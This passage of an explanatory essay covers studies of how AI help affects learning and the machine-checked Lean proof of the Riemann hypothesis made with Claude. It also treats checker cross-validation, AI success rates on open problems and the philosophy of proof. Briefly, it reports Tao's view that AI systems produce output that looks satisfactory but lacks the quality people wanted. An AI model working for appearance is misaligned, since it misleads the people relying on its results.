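| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The pattern suggests that people learned more when they used the assistant to understand the library. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored higher anyway.

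In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments in which people solved fraction problems. They gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-5 that had the correct solutions, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

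Much of that difference probably came from a design flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, because the assistant could supply answers to people who were poor at fractions. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI help. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

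In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. People who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it. Since neither group relied on AI, the gap between them probably reflects differences between the people. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. The groups did not differ significantly in the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who requested AI help did worse after it was removed.

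### Trials that found gains

Students sometimes learn more when they can use ordinary ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed it answered 6.3 percentage points more questions correctly, from a baseline of 56.3%. Their advantage was about as large on a longer test a week later (0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 on the first test).

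These students used AI more to explain difficult concepts (44%) than to draft responses (16%), and those with access spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. The gain of 6.3 points is modest, equal to about a third of a question on a five-question test. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have inflated their scores.

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people learning mathematics to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT hints led to significantly larger learning gains than no help. The gains from the two kinds of hints did not differ significantly, but this does not show that they were equal.

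OpenAI tested study mode, a ChatGPT setting meant to guide students through a problem step by step. Students with access scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students without AI, but showed no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced study time. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

### What might explain the difference

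The best evidence on giving hints instead of answers comes from Bastani and colleagues, who randomly assigned classes to the two assistants. But GPT Tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, so the hints may not explain the whole difference in results. A third assistant with the same solutions and notes but permission to give answers would have separated these effects. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues helps a little by showing that harm doesn't require wrong answers, since their assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse after losing it. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, a review, also favours hints over direct answers, but some of the studies it relies on discussed the two designs without comparing them.

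People may learn more if they attempt a problem before seeing the machine's solution, but none of these studies tested this by randomly assigning some people to try first and others to see the solution first. All four grandmasters tried first, as does any Go player who reviews her own game with a program. However, the two programmers with the highest average quiz score let the assistant write code before asking about it. Two people are weak evidence, but their scores are a reason not to assume that an unaided attempt is essential.

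Liu and colleagues showed everyone, with or without AI, the correct solution right after each wrong answer, and the people with AI still did worse later, so immediate feedback is not enough on its own. Go programs also give immediate feedback, which may be one reason people learn well from them, but none of these studies compared immediate with delayed feedback.

Professional Go players also have a strong reason to learn, because they must play without a program in tournaments. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students knew they would take the exam without AI, and it counted towards their grades. But the students judged their own progress poorly, whereas a Go professional who has learned nothing from a program will find out by losing games. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they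 had done better in the exam when they had not.

The trials with students and programmers lasted from minutes to a few sessions, while Go players have studied with programs for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but not at the scale of everyday AI use, while companies' usage records cover that scale but don't show what users can do without help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tries to fill this gap with records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that does not enforce limits on AI. Users whose records had stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for major international contests. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. But the users chose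 for themselves whether to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already improving slowly.

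## Mathematical proofs of 2026 that were checked by machine before anyone understood them

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had presented the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consists of 17,374,215 lines in the formal language Lean, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work, so nobody can study it the way a grandmaster can study one of AlphaZero's moves, where the position and the line of play fit on a page.

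The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0, determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude. He began in earnest on 6 October, found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November and had a more general result the next day. He published a four-page note and the Lean files but no ordinary paper, because he thought a full write-up would be unreadable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

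Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Anthropic, Alpöge's employer, made its stock-market debut in the same week. Neither Alpöge nor the company was neutral, so it mattered a great deal that outsiders could check the proof without trusting either.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be stacked more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a panel of twelve referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. In January 2003, Hales announced a project to have a computer check every step, and he finished it in August 2014.

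Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, uses two programs to construct and check a proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a user writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and asks Lean to show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). A large program called the elaborator fills in the details the user left out, such as which law of arithmetic applies, and writes a complete derivation. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic.

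A fault in the elaborator does little harm, because the kernel should reject a wrong derivation. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Most proofs also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have formalized.

Formalization used to be very slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned to spend five years on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura says AI did the work in 11 days, in an interview in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

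### The checks on the Riemann proof

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities worked through them in a day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states full confidence in the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a more detailed log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

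Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and dozens of other people also compiled them and obtained the same exported proof. This rules out missing files and steps that fail Lean's checks, but not gaps, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof and only prints a warning. Lean files can also run programs while they compile, so a malicious author could in principle tamper with the record of what the kernel had checked. The communities therefore ran their checkers on an export of the proof, which is a list of definitions and derivations with no programs to run. The export is about 62 gigabytes unpacked.

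A kernel checks whatever statement it receives, even if that statement is not the intended theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a complicated statement that means something else, then prove it. An author could even redefine the natural numbers so that an easy theorem looks like a famous one.

Alpöge proved a statement that others had already written in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced it. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the excluded values of that form are exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value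 there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

Members of the community put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independently written tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library. He also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which could have exposed a mistake in Mathlib's definition.

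The same comparison covered four more theorems. One extends the hypothesis to all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians have conjectured the same pattern for much wider families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

**Whether the proof assumes anything it should not.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If Alpöge's files had declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, they would have compiled and "proved" exactly the right theorem. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a "sorry" anywhere in the argument would appear in the list too. Sutherland found only three, all standard in Lean:

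- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- If a collection is not empty, one can choose a member of it.
- If one groups things that count as equivalent, equivalent things belong to the same group.

Mathematicians use principles like these routinely, and none of them mentions prime numbers or the zeta function.

**Agreement with other checkers**

Lean's kernel has had bugs, and a false proof might pass because of one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The table combines Sutherland's 20 November log with the 22 November update described in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

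| Checker | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Each of the 175,187 compiled files | Accepted all of them |
| Lean's own kernel | The whole export in one run | Still running on 22 November |
| nanoda, written separately in Rust | The whole export | Accepted it in 28 minutes, using 80 parallel threads |
| con-leche, current version | The whole export, almost 1.5 million declarations | Accepted it in just over 3 minutes, using 64 threads |
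| lean4lean | Each compiled file | Accepted all of them, after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps for five |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | The whole export | No verdict, because they did not support one type of definition in the proof |

The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export, but Sutherland's log shows no completed run of either. Other people may have finished those runs. The discrepancy makes little difference, because two separately written checkers had accepted the whole export and Lean's own kernel had accepted every file.

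### What remains to be trusted

Sutherland's log shows that he ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that helped find the proof, which would be worrying if his log were the only evidence. Other people also compiled the files and ran the checkers on their own machines, and anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche.

It is also unnecessary to trust that the export reproduces Alpöge's files correctly. If the steps in the export prove the statement in the export, and that statement is the one in Mathlib, then the hypothesis is true wherever the steps came from. For con-leche and con-ron, a formal proof about the checker's logic also shows that they cannot accept a false theorem as long as set theory is consistent, which nearly all of modern mathematics assumes.

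One still has to trust that several programs on many machines do not share a fault, and that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is right. Specialists had examined that definition before anyone had a proof to defend. According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of an error is about zero. That seems fair, and there is more reason to trust this proof than there was to trust the proof of the Kepler conjecture after twelve referees had spent four years on it.

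Alessandro Masullo released a conventional proof of the hypothesis the same day, in a paper that mathematicians can read. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that the logic of Masullo's proof has gaps, and that he called it incomplete and said Alpöge's announcement had prompted him to release it. Readability would therefore have been a poor reason for a non-specialist to prefer his proof to the unreadable one.

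### From a checked proof to one that people can follow

Mathematicians began to take the proof apart on the day it appeared. An online guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), describes one hard estimate followed by two steps of a familiar kind:

1. The estimate concerns sums over the primes up to *x*, with their expected size subtracted, so that only the fluctuation is left. The proof shows that suitable combinations of these sums stay below *x* to the power 1/2 + 9ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds at every point of certain ranges that run from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), and there are such ranges with *Y* as large as one likes.
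2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the sums fluctuate too much for this bound. Therefore no such zero exists.
3. The non-trivial zeros are arranged symmetrically around the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, and step 2 has excluded that partner. All the non-trivial zeros must therefore lie on the line.

Machine checks confirmed separately that the estimate implies the hypothesis. The hard part is the estimate itself, which the proof derives from long chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The idea goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting using a method from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found that the chains could replace this method and that Claude worked out how long they had to be, roughly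 the square root of *x*. The guide's makers had read this part in the source files but had individually checked only some of its pieces.

The proof may turn out to be much shorter than it looks. Datta reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. That would be less than half a percent of the original, and at ten seconds a line someone could read it in about five weeks of full-time work. Line counts are also a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. The Erdős proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean for 18 pages of prose, or about 67,000 lines per page.

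Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had published a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk, a Hong Kong technology site. But the number theorist and Fields Medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof, and he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it had come from AI. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that checking every line of an ordinary paper leaves a reader with a deep understanding of why the result is true. A computer had checked this proof, and he said he still had to do the work.

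Mathematicians can use the result before they understand it. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told *Scientific American* that a proof people understood would also complete a partly known dictionary between different branches of mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

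The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has been more cautious than the Lean community. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and Alpöge has not yet written a paper. In December, the institute had not decided whether to award him the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The article adds that any award must wait until formal verification is complete. The rules would have delayed a proof written by hand just as long, so the delay is not evidence against this one.

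Mathematicians have already rewritten an earlier AI proof for human readers. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form three such pairs, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four points can form at most five, as two such triangles sharing a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the number could grow only slightly faster than *n* itself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this with an argument short enough for mathematicians to read and rewrite. The Riemann proof is very long, so anyone who rewrites it will first have to find a short argument within it.

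### The Navier–Stokes problem and the choice of statement

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is undisputed, but it is harder to say what would count as solving the Navier–Stokes problem, another Clay Institute prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water, and the problem is, roughly, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time.

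Alpöge worked on a related question with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Hindustan Times, the two released papers in September showing that a smooth external force can make some equations of fluid flow break down. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a force. OpenAI's formal proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. De Moura told Superinteressante that it had passed checks by members of the Lean community, who used verifiers they built themselves. According to the magazine, mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

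Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown, so using one does not by itself disqualify a result. But if breakdown requires a specially designed force, the result does not show that a fluid left to itself would ever break down, and many researchers most want to know whether it would. A proof checker cannot resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the theorem is true. In late November, Hindustan Times still listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only prize problem solved.

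### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The company had posed about 4,000 problems. It supplied formal proofs for roughly 42% of the main results, which would be about 300 manuscripts if each has one main result. It warned that the others could contain errors. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error and revised fourteen others.

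Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because it includes only what people noticed in a day, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers. The three withdrawals also show that errors in such a collection are not independent, since one wrong sign can invalidate every argument that uses the same step.

By November, the published total had fallen from 722 to 719, according to Mehta, which matches the three withdrawals in October. This suggests no further withdrawals, although the figure may repeat an early count, and it does not include revisions. A low number of corrections would be reassuring only if many experts had looked for errors. First Proof's reviewers needed at least 1.2 reviewer-days per solution. At that rate, reading the roughly 420 manuscripts without formal proofs would take about 500 reviewer-days.

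The formalized manuscripts are much more trustworthy, but most of them, unlike the Riemann proof, can't rely on a formal statement already in Mathlib, written and examined by people with no stake in a particular proof. Mathlib contains statements of only some famous conjectures. For a less famous result, someone has to write a new formal statement, and a specialist then has to compare it with the claim in the manuscript. Mehta remarks that even the computer checks on these results can go wrong. If they do, a mistranslated statement is a more likely cause than an error in the kernel.

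For some subjects, Mathlib has lacked even the definitions needed to write such a statement. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom Math says algebraic geometry was a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics before his company worked through the Stacks Project. If other mathematicians can build on that work, they should be able to check more results of this kind, but someone will still have to write each statement correctly.

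### How often AI systems solve open problems

Judging a system's ability requires counting its failures as well as its successes, but Alpöge's formally verified proof would be just as correct if Claude had failed on a thousand other conjectures. If a proof is written in prose and unverified, the system's failures also affect whether a reader should believe it.

The number of problems attempted is public for several trials. The last column shows a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, calculated as if the problems were a random sample of their kind.

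| Trial | Problems attempted | Solved | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, October 2026, best system | 10 | 9 | 90% | 55–100% |
| First Proof, October 2026, GPT-6 Astra queried directly | 10 | 7 | 70% | 35–93% |
| Formal proof search on open Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.2–4.8% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, pre-release GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.4–10% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the problems are different. First Proof used research problems, which can be very hard even if nobody has tried and failed to solve them. Everyone who has tried to solve the open Erdős problems has failed, although some of these problems have received far less effort than others. A system can therefore do most of what a strong researcher does in a day and still solve only one in forty of the problems researchers have left unsolved.

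The two rates for Erdős problems are similar, although the systems worked differently. Both trials required a formal proof, so neither result depends on a reader's patience or how persuasively a model writes. First Proof relied on expert reviewers, who can miss errors, but it could include problems that are hard to state in Lean.

The success rate on open problems also depends on how much is spent on the attempts. Epoch AI allowed $300 per problem, so Astra's two solutions cost at most about $10,200 each, including the money spent on failures. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five of the 68 problems, or 7%.

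The success rate in OpenAI's release appears much higher, but it is not comparable with the rates for Erdős problems, because OpenAI chose the problems itself and a manuscript might solve only part of a problem or more than one. If each manuscript solved one problem, 722 out of about 4,000 would be 18%, or between 7% and 8% counting only the 42% of manuscripts with formal proofs. The release is still more informative than a list of successes alone, because it shows that more than 3,000 of the problems led to no published manuscript.

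No comparable figures exist for famous conjectures. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though it had found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Three months later, Alpöge and an internal version of Claude succeeded. Anthropic has not published how many other attempts it made on this problem or how many other famous problems it tried, so nobody outside the company can estimate how likely Claude is to solve the next one.

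## Whether a verified proof that nobody understands is mathematical knowledge

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. They reasoned that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements could occur in it. Anyone could rerun the program, but no mathematician could realistically read through all the cases, as Enayat (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*.

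The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He held that a proof must convince mathematicians, and that they must be able to formalize it and survey it, confirming each step for themselves. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because they trusted the machine and the program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that either the theorem had no proof in the traditional sense or mathematicians now accepted experimental evidence as part of a proof.

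Tymoczko compared appealing to a computer in a proof to a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs, but later he says only that a proof is too long to print and that he has checked it. Other Martians begin to use "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence for the reliability of computers than the Martians have for Simon's.

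Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, so they can adopt another way of finding out without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that the experimental element was not new. Someone who multiplies two large numbers in the middle of a proof relies on her own accuracy, and her evidence for that accuracy is her record of correct calculations.

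These replies make a convincing case that people knew the theorem was true. Human checking is fallible too. Klowden and Tao (2026, *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*) note that mistakes are common in published mathematics and that referees do not always check long papers line by line. But Tymoczko was right that something had changed. Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians came to accept large computer proofs once authors shared code that others could run, stated the computed parts as separate lemmas and added data that would reveal a malfunction. In their view, this moved the standards of proof closer to those of the natural sciences.

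In a 1994 essay quoted in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026), the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy less to doubt than to a desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared mathematicians to people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they wanted understanding, not a list of answers. He measured the success of mathematics by whether it helps people understand the subject and think about it more clearly.

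### A machine that settles every statement

In 1999, Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that immediately answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement typed into it. No such machine is possible, but Rav asked what would happen to mathematics if there were one. If mathematicians prove theorems only to find out what is true, they could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures.

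Rav imagined a machine that could tell mathematicians whether any conjecture is true. He thought it would be a disaster, because most of what mathematicians learn from a proof is in its methods, constructions and connections to other problems rather than in the theorem. Enayat adds that mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know. They may value a second proof more than the first because its method works elsewhere or because it removes an unnecessary assumption.

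The thought experiment shows that mathematicians want more than a verdict on whether a statement is true, but it doesn't show that a verdict gives them no knowledge. On most accounts of knowledge, someone who asked a perfectly reliable machine whether 2,029 is prime would know the answer. Rav may also have underestimated what people could learn from his machine. They could find out which assumptions a theorem needs by asking whether it still holds without each one. They could even extract a proof one character at a time, by asking whether any of the theorem's shortest formal proofs begins with "a", then whether any begins with "b", and so on.

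A proof extracted in this way might look much like the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is complete and correct but very hard to read. Such a proof gives people more than a yes-or-no answer, because they can take it apart, simplify it and test which pieces it needs. They still have to do that work before they understand it.

### Whether a formal derivation is enough

According to what philosophers call the standard view, an ordinary proof is correct if it corresponds to a derivation in a formal system. Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of the view, wrote in 2021 that an informal statement is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. On this view, mathematicians who judge an ordinary proof correct are in effect judging that such a derivation exists, even if they do not think of it that way. Jody Azzouni counts it in the view's favor that it explains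 why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct.

On the standard view, a formal derivation is enough to justify a theorem, provided that it derives the right statement. Several programs have confirmed the derivation of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians wrote and examined the statement before anyone had a proof. The standard view therefore implies that people are justified in accepting the hypothesis, whether or not anyone has read the derivation.

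Klowden and Tao use Fermat's Last Theorem to show why the formal statement must be the right one. The theorem says that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version allows 0 as a natural number, it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A machine could then formally disprove that version without disproving the intended theorem.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning that it serves the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs. They give two reasons why it isn't sufficient. The first is that a correct proof may establish something no mathematician has reason to care about, which is clearly not true of the Riemann hypothesis. The second is that a good proof shows why a theorem is true, so a proof that no person can understand, even one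 of the Riemann hypothesis, does not contribute to what mathematicians are trying to do.

To show that correctness isn't necessary, they describe mistakes that led to important mathematics:

- Henri Poincaré founded the field now called algebraic topology in a series of papers full of errors. He claimed that any three-dimensional space that a certain algebraic test cannot distinguish from a sphere must be a sphere. He then found a space that refuted this and replaced the claim with the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and related questions led to four Fields Medals, one of which Grigori Perelman declined.
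- In 1938, Lev Pontryagin made an error in calculating how high-dimensional spheres can map onto one another. The episode led to a construction that became a basic tool of topology.
- Gottlob Frege tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. As his final volume was going to press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a proof that the axioms contradicted each other. The effort to repair the damage helped produce modern set theory.

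The best reply is that people can learn from a failed proof, as they can from a failed experiment, even though it doesn't justify its conclusion. Poincaré's original claim was false, so nobody could have known it. Weatherall and Wolfson say the value lies in the whole process of proving, including the mistakes, but they concede that only a correct argument can give satisfactory justification in the end. The standard view is about justification, so these cases don't refute it.

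The standard view also allows that mathematicians should want more than justification. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), Avigad warns that mathematics will matter less to other fields if all it can offer them is the advice to rely on ChatGPT.

Weatherall and Wolfson's further argument does concern justification. They regard formal logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason. In their view, fitting this theory is not what makes a proof correct, just as a theory of gravitation is not what makes the Earth orbit the Sun. They may be right. But astronomers can still use a theory of gravitation to predict an eclipse, and Weatherall and Wolfson accept that a formal check can be good evidence in the same way. Such evidence for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough to be confident that the hypothesis is true.

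They also claim that we can learn nothing from the marks on a page about whether a proof can be formalized unless we consider the human activity that produced them. This is hard to maintain after November 2026, when the checkers established that the Riemann proof was formally correct without using any information about how Alpöge and Claude had found it.

### Who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true

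Defenders and critics of the standard view are partly answering different questions: whether people know that the hypothesis is true, which people know it, and whether anyone knows why it is true. On accounts of knowledge that emphasise reliability, people do know that it is true, because the checks would very probably have exposed a false proof. People who can explain why the checkers deserve trust also meet the demand that a believer have good reasons.

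Many people can therefore know that the theorem is true, though in different ways. Those who ran the checkers know it from evidence they gathered themselves. Someone who read the Lean community's statement knows it by testimony, which is also how most people know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. On Popper's view, the Lean files would contain objective knowledge even if nobody had opened them.

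According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge has not fully mastered some parts of his proof, including higher-rank automorphic forms. For those parts he has to rely on the checkers, like everyone else. This is unusual, because in the past readers could usually assume that the author of a proof understood it. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, imagine two identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. Both establish the same theorems, but a reader can no longer take the second as evidence that somebody has understood them.

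Mathematicians already relied on results whose proofs they had not read. Many have cited the classification of finite simple groups, although its original proof fills thousands of journal pages and hardly anyone has read all of it. But each part of that proof had at least one author who understood it. When Alpöge released his proof, it may have contained parts that no person understood.

A theorem whose proof nobody understands can still be useful as a premise. Suppose Carla wants to know whether a 100-digit number is prime. Dividing it by every prime up to its square root could take more than 10⁴⁷ divisions. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed that about 106,000 quick tests are enough if the Riemann hypothesis holds for all Dirichlet L-functions, and the new proof establishes that it does. If her number passes all the tests, she can know that it is prime without knowing why the hypothesis is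 true. Other methods could already do this without the hypothesis, so she gains less in practice than the number theorists whose theorems assumed it.

Weatherall and Wolfson grant that knowing a theorem is true can be valuable because it helps prove others. This concession weakens their claim that a proof no person can understand contributes nothing to mathematics. If such a proof establishes a theorem that people then use in proofs they do understand, it has contributed something.

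### From a generated proof to a settled theory

Mathematicians aim not only to solve problems but also to build theories, train students and add to a shared body of knowledge. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that progress on one of these aims used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique, which other researchers then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress on the other aims.

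Tao expects the connection to weaken if people pursue only solutions, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He thinks AI makes this more likely because AI systems are good at producing output that looks satisfactory but lacks the quality people wanted, and because AI companies have a financial interest in results they can advertise.

He starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds whatever is missing, until he has five stages. If AI speeds up the early stages more than the later ones, unfinished work will pile up between them.

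| Stage | What has to happen | What piles up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or an AI system produces a proof | Proofs that nobody has verified |
| Verification | Experts or a proof assistant confirm that it is correct | Correct proofs without a readable account |
| Exposition | Someone explains the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it | Readable papers waiting for volunteer referees |
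| Digestion and acceptance | Other mathematicians review the result, absorb it and use its ideas | Published results that nobody has worked into a wider theory |
| Settled theory | The field finds the right proof and the natural general form, and teaches them to students | Nothing further, but Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable |

Proofs get stuck at different stages. The Riemann proof passed verification within a day and then needed exposition. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with a readable text but no formal proof, so they still needed verification. Tao describes a similar backlog on a website that collects Erdős problems. The site has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has volunteered to check. Some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them.

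AI may also speed up exposition. Tao finds that current systems often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the important ones, but he expects them to improve. He worries that they might also write too smoothly. In a human-written paper, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling with such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. This is one exceptionally able reader's experience, and others might have learned more from a clearer text.

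Weatherall and Wolfson consider an AI system that writes textbooks about its own theorems, records lectures and answers questions. They accept that mathematicians could learn from it, but insist that only what the mathematicians make of the material would be a contribution to mathematics. This is partly a decision about what to call a contribution. If people came to understand a theory because a machine had explained it well, it would be odd to give the explanation no credit.

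Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard even a proof verified by a proof assistant as "incomplete" if no person can properly explain it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. This is compatible with the standard view, because a proof can justify a theorem and still leave much of the work undone.

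The rule makes sense for journals, whose referees have little time, but it would make less sense for public releases in general. Alpöge could not have explained the whole proof on 20 November, and other mathematicians could begin simplifying and explaining it only because he had made the files public.

### What people understood by early December

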